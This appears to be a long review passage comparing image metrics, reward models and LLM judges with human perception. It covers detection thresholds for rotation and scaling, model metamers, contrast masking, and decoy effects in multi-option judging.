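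The exact thresholds may partly reflect how the metrics were tested. The researchers tested rotations in steps of 0.1 degrees, so the ImageNet rotation thresholds are only one or two steps from zero. Rotating a digital picture also requires recalculating its pixels, which can blur it slightly, and the metrics may have responded partly to the blur. For scaling, the researchers used only enlargements that gave an even number of pixels. The smallest for a CIFAR-10 picture is from 32 to 34 pixels, a factor of 1.0625, and all six metrics' thresholds on that collection are between 1.052 and 1.067. For a picture 256 pixels wide, the smallest factor would be 1.008, almost exactly the ImageNet thresholds. The scale thresholds may therefore reflect the sizes tested more than the metrics. The rotation result is safer, since even a threshold of half a degree would be far below the human one.

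### The order of sensitivities

Because few metrics could be expected to match human thresholds exactly, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added a less demanding test. It asks only whether a metric is most sensitive to the changes that people are most sensitive to. Degrees and scale factors have no common unit, so the researchers measured each change by its energy, meaning how much it alters the pixel values. Human sensitivity is the inverse of the energy at the threshold:

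sensitivity = 1 / ‖i − T_θ(i)‖₂.

People are more sensitive to an enlargement than to yellower light if they notice the enlargement after a smaller change to the pixels. A metric's sensitivity is the slope of D, its distance between the original and altered images, as the energy of the change increases. RMSE is excluded from this test because it is the measure of energy.

On ImageNet pictures, people were most sensitive to scaling, followed by translation, rotation, red–green changes and yellow–blue changes. We can count how many of the ten pairs of changes each metric puts in the same order as people do. A random ordering would match five pairs on average.

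| Metric | Order on ImageNet, most sensitive first | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptNet | translation, scale, rotation, yellow–blue, red–green | 8 of 10 |
| DISTS | rotation, scale, red–green, yellow–blue, translation | 6 of 10 |
| SSIM | yellow–blue, translation, scale, red–green, rotation | 4 of 10 |
| LPIPS | yellow–blue, rotation, red–green, translation, scale | 1 of 10 |
| PIM | yellow–blue, red–green, rotation, scale, translation | 1 of 10 |

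No metric reproduced the full human order on any of the four collections, so none passed this test either. The test is still strict, because there are 120 possible orders. Counting pairs shows differences that a pass or fail result hides. PerceptNet made two swaps between neighbours, while LPIPS and PIM almost reversed the human order, even though PIM had one of the two best thresholds for translation.

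The order of a metric's thresholds is also less likely to be an artifact of the method. Converting distances into ratings stretches or compresses all of the metric's curves in the same way. If the curves for two changes do not cross, the same curve reaches the cut-off first, whichever conversion and cut-off are used.

### How much the assumptions matter

The threshold comparison depends on a single cut-off of 0.44 for every kind of change, which assumes that two changes with the same rating are equally easy to detect. But people might clearly see that a photograph has tilted and still think its quality is good. A visible rotation would then have a rating below 0.44, and a metric that predicted the ratings perfectly would have a rotation threshold above the human one. The real metrics' rotation thresholds were far below the human one, so this problem cannot explain the main result.

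A second difficulty is that the conversion comes from TID2013, whose distortions include noise, compression artifacts and changes in contrast or colour, but no rotations. The test therefore measures whether the metrics react to rotation as mildly as people do, relative to the kinds of damage in TID2013. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether one score treats different changes fairly. However, a single curve cannot fit 24 kinds of damage perfectly, and the range of ± 0.05 covers only the uncertainty in the human cut-off.

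For LPIPS, the conversion gives a cut-off distance of 0.017. If distance grows in proportion to the angle, the correct cut-off would have to be 24 times as large, about 0.41, to raise the ImageNet threshold from 0.15 to 3.6 degrees. An error in the curve could easily change a close result, but it is very unlikely to account for a difference this large.

The same calculation shows a risk in using these cut-offs as tolerances. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues list a cut-off for each metric and suggest that people cannot see differences below it. A developer who ignored LPIPS distances below 0.017 might handle noise and compression reasonably well, but would still penalize rotations of one or two degrees that most people don't notice.

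The five observers made 1,500 choices, or 75 at each level of damage. That is enough to fit a curve for those five, but five people are too few to represent the public. In the disk experiment mentioned earlier, individual thresholds differed by more than a factor of three. Differences that large could determine whether DISTS or PIM passes the test for translation, but they could not close the gap for rotation.

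Thresholds depend on the picture as well as the observer. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024) found in *RAID-Database* that people perceive a rotation more strongly in a picture with a marked horizon than in one without horizontal features. An evaluator that tolerated 3.6 degrees of rotation in every picture might therefore accept a seascape that looks obviously crooked.

### Comparing whole curves

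The RAID experiments also offer a way to avoid the TID2013 ratings. The researchers showed 105 observers two pairs of pictures at a time, all versions of the same photograph with the same kind of distortion, and asked which pair differed more. Their method, maximum likelihood difference scaling, assumes that an observer chooses the pair (x₃, x₄) over the pair (x₁, x₂) when

|ψ(x₄) − ψ(x₃)| − |ψ(x₂) − ψ(x₁)| + ε > 0.

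Here ψ(x) is the perceived strength of the distortion and ε is random noise in the observer. A program finds the values of ψ and the amount of noise that best fit the observers' choices. Dividing ψ by the standard deviation of the noise gives a curve in units of the observers' uncertainty.

For one photograph, the perceived strength of rotation was 0.55 units at 2 degrees, 1.04 at 4 degrees and 4.92 at 18 degrees. It reached one unit at about 3.8 degrees, close to the 3.6-degree threshold from the forced-choice experiment. The method needs 210 comparisons for each photograph and distortion, but it covers both barely visible and obvious changes. *RAID-Dataset* (2025), a later release, contains more than 40,000 comparisons by 210 observers.

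RAID and TID2013 both cover noise, and their results for it broadly agree (the correlation is −0.8, negative because stronger perceived distortion means a lower quality score). The RAID researchers looked at examples of pictures on which the two databases disagreed and found their own values more convincing. That is some reason to doubt the TID2013 ratings, although independent observers would have been better judges.

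A follow-up by Daudén-Oliver, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues (2025), *Response to Affine Transforms of Image Distance Metrics and Humans*, applied difference scaling to the same six metrics on five of the photographs. The metrics had no internal noise to serve as a unit, so the researchers scaled each curve by the distance between the original and its most distorted version. This allows the shapes of the curves to be compared, but it cannot give a threshold.

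For rotation, translation and scaling, the curves for both people and the metrics were nearly straight. The metrics did worse at predicting which photographs made a distortion most noticeable. For rotation, all six rank correlations with people were negative, and three were −0.90, which suggests that the metrics were most sensitive to rotation in the photographs where people noticed it least. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with five photographs only a perfect match or a perfect reversal could have been. A metric that adds up differences over the whole picture may react strongly to fine texture, whereas people can detect rotation from a single horizon.

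Compression researchers can also use the JND scales mentioned earlier instead of quality ratings. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* compares metrics separately above and below 1 JND, so that good performance on obvious damage doesn't hide poor performance on subtle damage. It found no earlier study that had systematically tested metrics below 1 JND. JPEG, the image-standards committee, has published example pictures with scores in JND units. Comparing a metric with these scores still requires fitting a conversion from its distances to JNDs, and the scores cover compression, not rotation.

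### A model that matched human thresholds

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, August 2026), a study of scatterplots, had a much better result. It used human data that Harrison and colleagues had published in 2014. Participants saw two scatterplots side by side and chose the one with the higher correlation, r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

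Reda and colleagues gave the same task to a model. It first computes about 1,000 statistics for each plot, such as the strength of edges at different angles and sizes, using an existing model of early human vision. A linear classifier then uses the difference between the two plots' statistics to choose the left or right plot. The researchers trained the classifier on the true correlations, without any human answers, using 2,000 pairs at each of six starting levels from 0.3 to 0.8.

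The test used 100 simulated participants, each judging 400 new pairs of plots per correlation level. A psychometric function was fitted to the model's choices, the human answers were refitted in the same way, and the 75% point was taken as the JND. At all six levels, the model's average JND fell within the human 95% confidence interval or very close to it. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, both had a JND of about 0.1. Both also became better at telling plots apart as the correlation rose. The simulated participants varied less than real ones because they were all the same model shown different plots.

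One reason for the success is that the model makes choices that can be wrong, so researchers can measure its threshold the same way they measure a person's, without ratings, conversion or a borrowed cut-off. The model makes errors because every plot contains a new random set of 100 points and the image statistics indicate the correlation only approximately.

A forced choice alone would not have fixed the affine test. Given the original for comparison, a metric without noise can pick out the rotated copy every time, even at a tenth of a degree, because only the original has a distance of zero, so its threshold would be close to zero. To get a meaningful threshold from choices, researchers need items that vary from trial to trial or a model with its own noise.

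The scatterplot model also learned the one judgment it was tested on, from plots in the same style as those in the human experiment, whereas the six image metrics had not been trained to judge rotation.

The match may also depend partly on the choice of classifier. Reda and colleagues used a simple linear one and note that this choice strongly affects how well the model can use the statistics. A more powerful classifier might have detected smaller differences than people can. The improvement at higher correlations is weaker evidence of human-like vision than it looks, because sampling error also shrinks as correlation rises. In samples of 100 points from a bivariate normal distribution, the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about (1 − r²)/10, which falls from 0.09 at r = 0.3 to 0.04 at r = 0.8. An evaluator with only rough evidence about the distribution could therefore show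 the same pattern without otherwise resembling human vision.

Correlation was also the relevant change in this task, and the study did not measure which nuisance changes the model tolerates. Reda and colleagues point out that filled and outlined points can produce quite different image statistics, so a change of drawing style might distort the model's judgments. They propose testing the model on other charts, including parallel coordinates, which draw each data point as a line between two axes. People usually judge correlation less well in parallel coordinates than in scatterplots, but they do unexpectedly well when the correlation is weakly negative. A model that matches human perception should show the same exception.

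## Changes that an evaluator misses and people notice

The image metrics in the affine test were sensitive to rotations that people miss. An evaluator can also fail in the opposite way, called excessive invariance, by giving the same output for inputs that people easily tell apart. A threshold test can find this only for the kinds of change it includes. A metric could match human thresholds for rotation, translation and scale and still return a distance of zero between a photograph of a dog and something that looks like television static, and nobody would think to test that pair.

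Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used a search program to choose the changes instead. For each of 77 output units of an image classifier, each responding to one kind of object, such as cups, they searched for images as different as possible from a reference image that still produced a similar response. The typical pixel value changed by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than under any rotation, shift or rescaling they tried. The response fell by about a third, much less than under the most extreme of those standard changes. A drop of a third is too large to call invariance, but the units tolerated changes that the standard tests don't cover.

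### Matching a model's activations

The usual way to look for excessive invariance is to construct metamers, inputs that differ physically but that a given observer or model treats as the same. The idea comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye has only three types of colour sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks and tested them on people. Their method has five steps:

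1. Run a reference, such as a photograph of a dog, through the network and record its activations A at one stage.
2. Run random noise through the same network and record its activations A′ at that stage.
3. Adjust the noise in small steps to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, while keeping the network fixed. Feather and colleagues used 24,000 steps.
4. Check the match. By three different measures, the two sets of activations had to be more alike than a million random pairs of natural images or sounds would lead one to expect. The network also had to put the metamer and the reference in the same class.
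5. Ask people what they see or hear.

These networks process their input in one direction, so if the activations for two inputs match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, and so does the final answer.

Feather and colleagues asked people to recognise the metamers rather than judge whether they looked the same as the originals. A network can learn to name objects without preserving every visible detail, so people could tell its metamers from the originals even if it recognised objects exactly as they do. Recognition is therefore a fairer test, and a metamer that people cannot recognise would also fail the stricter test of looking the same as the original.

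### Recognition falls at later stages

In the visual experiments, participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or truck. The images came from 400 photographs and from metamers of them made at different stages of ten standard networks. People can name nearly 90% of such photographs, and they recognised most metamers from early stages, which look much like the originals. Recognition fell from stage to stage, and at the last stages it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these last-stage images looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs.

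The auditory experiment gave a similar result. Participants heard two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks, and those metamers sounded like noise.

Networks trained without category labels still had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise, as did networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. Adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly find the small perturbation that most misleads the network and train it to give the right answer anyway, made metamers more recognisable in every visual network tested. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than natural images, and the task had only 16 categories, which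 made it easier to guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

It is unclear why adversarial training makes a network's metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099). A network that resists an attack ignores a change that people also ignore, but it can still ignore other changes that people notice.

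Anti-aliasing, which made LPIPS more tolerant of small shifts, also made metamers from the middle stages of AlexNet easier to recognise, though it did little for those from the last stages. The earlier example of a striped row suggests why it helped. Without blurring, the layer could miss the stripes entirely, so the striped row was a metamer of an empty one. Blurring made it match an even grey row instead, which is also how people see very fine stripes.

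Feather and colleagues point out that a network that only copied its input would pass the metamer test, because it would have no invariances. An evaluator therefore needs both this test and the threshold tests that reveal oversensitivity.

The results for late stages do not apply directly to every evaluator built on such a network. LPIPS adds up differences from several stages, so its distance reaches zero only if a picture also matches the reference at the early stages. A reward model that reads only the last hidden layer, like the one in *Nemotron-Cascade*, lacks this protection, although language models may not lose information the way image classifiers do.

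### The choice of search

A network has far more metamers than anyone can examine, and the search determines which of them people see. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, argued that this explains why earlier studies, including one by Feather's group from 2019, had reached conflicting conclusions. They wrote the quantity that the search minimises as

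‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x),

where x_t is the reference, x is the image under construction, g gives the network's activations and λ sets the weight of an extra term R. With R = 0, only the match counts, as in the main experiments of Feather and colleagues. A "human-leaning" R rewards smooth, natural-looking images. An adversarial R rewards images that look unlike the reference, as measured by LPIPS.

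Nanda and colleagues then calculated how often the finished image was closer to the reference than to the noise it started from. These are their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No extra term | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, standard training | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, adversarial training | 23% | 65% | 3% |
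| VGG16, adversarial training | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |

With no extra term, ResNet18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 percentage points after adversarial training. The human-leaning search reduces that lead to 14 points, and the adversarial search leaves every network near zero.

All these percentages come from LPIPS, which was used in place of human judges. Nanda and colleagues surveyed people only about images made with no extra term. The human and LPIPS results broadly agreed on which networks did better but often differed on how well they did. For an adversarially trained ResNet50, people matched 99.5% of the images to the reference, while LPIPS matched 54%. The adversarial column is also partly circular, because the search maximised LPIPS distance and the results were then scored with LPIPS.

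The objection is strongest against claims about how often a network's invariances differ from people's. It doesn't undermine an individual mismatch. If an image closely matches the activations and people can't recognise it, the network has an invariance that people lack, however the search found the image. A tester has to check the match after adding a term to the search, because the new term may make the match worse. When Feather and colleagues added strong smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first stage still met their criteria.

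Nanda and colleagues recommend using no extra term when comparing networks. An adversarial search is more useful when the evaluator will train another system. Training against a score does not discourage changes that leave the score the same, so a developer needs to know how bad those changes can be.

Tausani and colleagues give further evidence that the search matters. They had 25 people sort images into 12 categories. For an adversarially trained network, people recognised the images best when the search had maximised the difference in pixels, and less well when it had maximised the difference in a deep layer. For a network with standard training, the order was reversed. Ordinary metamers of the same networks show neither pattern, probably because they stay much closer to the reference.

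### Ensembles, human feedback and families of models

Feather and colleagues also found that people and other networks tend to recognise the same metamers. Much of a network's excessive invariance is therefore specific to that network, and matching several networks at once should remove some of it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search. Metamers from late stages of convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, became much more recognisable, but those from groups of standard vision transformers did not improve in the same way. The study measured recognition by other networks, so it does not show how much more recognisable the metamers would be to people.

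*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 families of networks fitted to predict people's brain-scan responses to pictures. The researchers made 9,000 metamers, which are images designed to leave a whole family's predictions unchanged. On a scale where 1 is the average difference between two unrelated pictures, these images changed the predictions of their own family by 0.09 and those of other families by 0.41. Images made for family A might also preserve family B's predictions fairly well, while images made for B did worse on A. A developer who screens one evaluator with another's metamers should therefore test both directions. This study did not ask people to judge the images either.

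*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers to guide its search for image alterations. Eight participants saw a photograph and an altered copy away from the centre of gaze, then said which of the two a third picture matched. A staircase procedure adjusted the size of the alteration towards the level at which people are right 70.7% of the time. The alterations followed statistical patterns in the features of an adversarially trained ResNet50, so the researchers did not have to name the alterations in advance.

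Changes to the picture based on the network's first layer had to be larger than those based on later layers before people noticed them. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer matches human vision less well. This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that the biggest mismatch is at late stages, because the two experiments measure opposite failures. Kamao and colleagues changed the network's activations and measured when people noticed, while Feather and colleagues kept the activations the same and found that people could no longer recognise the picture.

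The images at threshold can also be used to test metrics. People find them all equally hard to tell from the original, so a metric that matched human vision would give them equal distances. LPIPS and DISTS gave larger distances to the first-layer alterations than to the later-layer ones. Compared with people, both metrics are therefore too sensitive to first-layer alterations or not sensitive enough to later-layer ones.

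### Why many inputs must share a score

An evaluator that returns a single number must give many different inputs the same score. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a standard result from linear algebra to count the independent directions in which a small change to the input barely affects the output. If the input has d adjustable values and small changes can alter the output in r independent ways, there are d − r such directions. For a single score, r is at most 1, so a colour picture 256 pixels square, which has 196,608 values, has at least 196,607 of them.

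Text comes in whole words, so counting works better. A vocabulary of a thousand words gives 10³⁰ possible ten-word strings. A reward stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so on average more than 10²⁵ of these strings share each value. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the same applies to sensible replies. If an LLM judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, at least two of any eleven replies get the same score.

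Different answers often deserve equal scores, too. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. The model therefore scored two equally good answers 18 points apart and put a wrong answer slightly above one of them.

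Treating small reward gaps as ties makes an evaluator less likely to rank one equally good response above another, but more likely to miss real differences in quality. In a simplified model, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that quality comes in equal steps and that the reward varies uniformly by up to half a step in either direction. If a developer ignores gaps smaller than half a step, the evaluator correctly treats equally good responses as tied 75% of the time, but misses 12.5% of differences between neighbouring levels of quality.

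### A metamer test for a reward model

A reward model has a fault if it gives two responses the same score when people clearly rank one above the other. A metamer test would search for such pairs. No published study seems to do this, but the image studies suggest how it could work.

Suppose the correct ferry reply scores 2.0 and a copy with the wrong departure time scores 1.4. A language model could rewrite the wrong reply many times, adding warmth or detail but keeping the error, until a version scores within 0.05 of 2.0. People with the timetable would then choose the better reply. If 90% choose the correct one, instead of the 50% that equal scores predict, the evaluator is missing a Bradley-Terry reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

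In this example the error lowered the reward model's score by 0.6, but the extra polish offset the drop. In other pairs the error might not affect the score at all. Scoring each edit separately would distinguish the two cases. The developer could also compare the two replies' activations in the last hidden layer. If they differ, retraining the final step that turns them into a score may be enough to separate the replies, but if they are identical, no change to that step can help.

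Nanda and colleagues' objection also applies here. A search limited to fluent rewrites finds mistakes that a chatbot might make, while an unrestricted search may mostly find gibberish with a respectable score. The developer should report the search method and also test randomly chosen pairs with equal scores, to learn how common the problem is outside the search. Chance can also produce lopsided results. If 40 readers choose at random, about one pair in 450 will split 30 to 10 or more unevenly, so any pair that stands out in a large search needs a second test with new readers. Those readers should have time to check the facts, since people often miss errors in text.

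Two existing studies come close to showing that an evaluator misses changes people notice. The first, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), tested a small reward model for mathematics, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on sets of 4 to 32 answers to the same question. Of the changes tested, removing the question altered the ranking of the answers least. This could be excessive invariance, because whether an answer is right depends on the question. But all the answers were attempts at the same problem, so their working may have revealed the question. A stronger test would pair the question with a sound solution to a different question.

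*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how people and reward models rank possible answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher. The models also disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between two models, which means that they put roughly 78% of pairs of answers in the same order. A researcher could use the study's data for a simple version of the metamer test by picking out answers with nearly the same reward, which the study did not look for, and checking how far apart people rank them.

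## How context alters what people notice and prefer

Human thresholds can change with the background researchers measure them against, and preferences can change with the options people are given. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky may be invisible on gravel, and a poor third option can change which of two good ones people choose.

An evaluator of image quality should usually respond to gravel in a picture as people do, because the gravel is part of what they will look at. Adding a poor third option doesn't change either of two good ones, so an evaluator that reorders the good ones because of it is usually making a mistake, even if people make the same one.

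### Contrast sensitivity, masking and contrast constancy

The contrast of a striped pattern is the difference in brightness between its light and dark stripes, relative to their average. People can detect medium-width stripes at lower contrast than wider or narrower ones. On a plain background, the easiest stripes to detect have about two to four light–dark pairs per degree of visual angle, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

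When a viewer moves twice as far from a striped pattern on a screen, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle doubles, so the contrast needed to see them changes even though the picture is the same. Hammou and colleagues point out that most image metrics ignore the physical resolution of the display. Such a metric can match human contrast sensitivity at only one viewing distance.

Damage in a photograph rarely falls on a plain background. Masking is the rise in a pattern's detection threshold caused by another pattern in the same place. Compression noise therefore has to be stronger in grass or hair than in a clear sky before people see it. A very faint background pattern can instead make a target easier to detect if their stripes line up.

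Detection thresholds are a poor guide to how strong a clearly visible pattern looks. At high contrast, stripes of different widths but equal physical contrast look about equally strong. Georgeson and Sullivan demonstrated this effect, called contrast constancy, in 1975 by having observers adjust one set of stripes until its contrast seemed to match another's. Suppose medium stripes become visible at 0.5% contrast and fine ones at 5% (both numbers invented). At 50% contrast, the medium stripes are at 100 times their threshold and the fine ones at only 10 times theirs, yet both appear to have roughly the same contrast. A metric that divided each contrast by its threshold would score the medium stripes ten times as high.

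### Thirty-four metrics as observers

Hammou and colleagues tested 34 image and video metrics on versions of these experiments. In the detection test, a metric compared a plain grey image with the same image plus a small patch of stripes. In the masking tests, both images also contained a background of stripes or random noise.

The researchers calculated an alignment score by correlating the metric's responses to patterns at fixed multiples of the human threshold with those multiples. With the invented thresholds above, medium stripes at 1% contrast and fine stripes at 10% are both at twice the threshold, so a metric with human sensitivity would respond equally to them. A metric based on pixel error would respond much more to the fine stripes.

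A matching test covered patterns well above threshold. For stripes of each width, the researchers found the contrast at which the metric's distance from a plain field equalled its distance for a reference pattern, then compared that contrast with the one people had chosen. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Detection | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise | Matching error (lower is better) |
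|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel error only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several scales) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| FovVideoVDP | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

ColorVideoVDP leads in detection partly because it uses the same sensitivity model as the test. SSIM reacts too strongly to very fine patterns, and applying it at several scales corrects much of this. LPIPS did well on masking without being trained on masking data. A faint, aligned background lowers people's detection thresholds, and LPIPS showed the same dip, but at higher contrasts than people do.

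None of the metrics reproduced contrast constancy. Those with a built-in contrast sensitivity function weighted strong patterns much the same as faint ones. PSNR gives every stripe width the same weight, which is about right for strong patterns but wrong for faint ones. A metric that passes a detection test therefore may not rank obvious damage correctly. Threshold data had the same limitation for the audio metric DPAM.

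Video adds context in time. People are most sensitive to flicker at about 8 cycles per second, and of the metrics tested, only FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP predicted this sensitivity. Hammou and colleagues attribute the other metrics' failures partly to comparing no more than a couple of frames, which is too few to distinguish slow flicker from fast.

### One invariance may cost another

The shift-tolerant version of LPIPS does much worse than LPIPS on masking. Its scores of 0.50 and 0.41 are close to those of PSNR (0.45 and 0.47), which ignores the background. The two versions of LPIPS have almost the same detection score, which suggests that the drop is specific to masking.

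The blurring that makes the metric shift-tolerant could plausibly cause this loss, because a network needs information about fine background texture to estimate how much that texture hides. But the evidence is a comparison of two rows in a table. Hammou and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of shift tolerance, and finished metrics may differ in their training as well as their design. A causal test would require retraining LPIPS with each design change separately, keeping the training the same, and repeating the masking tests on every version. Meanwhile, a developer who adds an invariance should rerun the tests for the others.

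Masking also means that a single tolerance for noise would be too strict for cluttered pictures or would let visible noise through in smooth ones. In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023) added nearly the same amount of noise to each of 48,046 small photographs. They calculated each metric's sensitivity by dividing the distance it gave between the original and noisy versions by the pixel error. For all five metrics tested, sensitivity tended to be lower in photographs with more contrast, as masking would predict.

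### How a third option changes a choice

The background in a photograph belongs to the item under evaluation. The other candidates in a choice do not, but they can still affect which one people prefer. Researchers distinguish three such effects:

- The attraction effect, or decoy effect, is a rise in the choice of an option when someone adds an inferior version of it.
- The compromise effect is a rise in the choice of an option when a more extreme addition makes it the middle one.
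- The similarity effect occurs when a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles.

Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and values experience in clinical decision-making and patient care equally. Candidate A has 3 years of decision-making and 6 of patient care, and candidate B has 6 and 3. When only these two apply, recruiters split evenly between them. The table uses invented percentages to show what might happen when a third person applies. Each cell gives the shares of recruiters choosing A, B and the third candidate, in that order.

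| Third candidate | If each candidate has a fixed score | With a context effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 years | 49%, 49%, 2% | 60%, 38%, 2% | Attraction |
| 1 and 8 years | 45%, 45%, 10% | 54%, 36%, 10% | Compromise |
| 3 and 6 years, like A | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 50%, 25% | Similarity |

The candidate with 2 and 5 years is worse than A on both counts but has more years of patient care than B. Almost nobody picks this decoy, but it makes A look better.

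Fixed scores cannot produce the shares in the third column. If candidate j has score uⱼ, the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ),

so P(A) / P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B), whoever else has applied. To allow for context, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from a formula in which the score depends on the whole set S of options:

uⱼ(S) = vⱼ + Σₖ vⱼ({k}) + Σₖ,ₗ vⱼ({k, l}) + ...

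Here vⱼ is the value of j by itself, vⱼ({k}) is how much the presence of k changes that value, and later terms cover larger groups. In the attraction row, the decoy adds ln(60/38), or about 0.46, to A's score. An LLM judge that reads all the responses in one prompt can add this term, but a reward model that reads each response separately can't, because it calculates A's score without the decoy.

Unlike in the other two rows, the recruiters' behaviour in the similarity row makes good sense. Half of them want someone like A, and they now have two such people to choose from. Fixed scores lead to the odd prediction that a duplicate of A takes votes from B. A developer who fitted fixed scores to the recruiters' choices would conclude that A is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, less than B, although recruiters value them equally. Asking people to compare two responses at a time avoids this error.

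An evaluator that scores responses separately can still be influenced by which responses were compared in its training data. In simulations with artificial preferences, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained a model on comparisons between two answers, R and B, and the model learned to give B, the majority's choice. After the researchers added comparisons with a third answer, G, the model almost always gave R.

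Suppose 55% of people prefer answer B to R, 55% prefer B to G, and 95% prefer R to G. Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. With 100 comparisons per pair, R wins 45 + 95 = 140 and B wins 55 + 55 = 110, so R gets the higher reward even though most people prefer B to R.

### From shoppers to language models

The attraction effect comes from consumer research. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto measured how people's choice between two products changed when a third appeared that was worse in every respect than only one of them. Other researchers have since found the effect in hiring, in choices between policies and in frogs. Two papers in 2014 reported that they could not replicate it. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect returns when experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

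In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the nurse example and five similar ones. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates because the models also strongly preferred particular positions and letters. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 choose the candidate resembling it more often in all six jobs, and GPT-4 in five. A candidate with 1 and 8 years also produced signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4. A warning that explained the attraction effect with an example did not reliably reduce the bias. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this bias by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

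An earlier study shows why researchers should test decoys in both directions. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had models choose between a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. For Flan-T5, a decoy meant to favour the cheap product raised its share by 20 percentage points, but one meant to favour the expensive product lowered that product's share by 18 points. The choice plainly depended on the third option, but not in the way the attraction effect predicts.

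All these models are old, and real responses aren't described by just two numbers. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested five current open-weight judges on generated images. Each judge saw the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt, plus a fourth that the judge had rated at least a point below the top two and had ranked below each of them in direct comparisons. The researchers tried up to fifty of these fourth images, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner was always the same. As a control for noise, they did the same with fifty nearly identical copies of one poor image.

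With Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner varied in 40.1% of sets when the added images differed and in 9.0% when they were near-copies. This difference ranged from 22 to 31 percentage points across the five judges. The added image almost never won. It also lost to both of the top two images, so the classic attraction effect does not predict that either would gain.

These figures come from a search over fifty images. A single poor image changed the winner about as often as a near-copy or a plain grey square did. So the judges' choice among good images depends on almost anything else in the prompt, and someone who can try many additions will often find one that changes the result.

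Text options can have a similar effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing an answer. Every added option changed the relative odds of the correct answer and its rival by more than random variation could explain. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but reduced accuracy.

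### Comparing two at a time

That loss of accuracy is a reason not to judge every item in isolation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge scored chatbot responses separately and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. On a scale where picking at random is 0% and always picking the better response is 100%, choosing by these separate scores achieved 21.1%. Showing the judge both responses together raised this to 61.2%.

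Chang and colleagues kept direct comparison but showed the judge only two images at a time. Their method, Swap-Pair, shows the judge each pair in both orders and adds the results, which cancels any constant preference for the first position. It must still combine the pairwise results to pick one winner, and simply counting wins can let a weak candidate influence the choice again.

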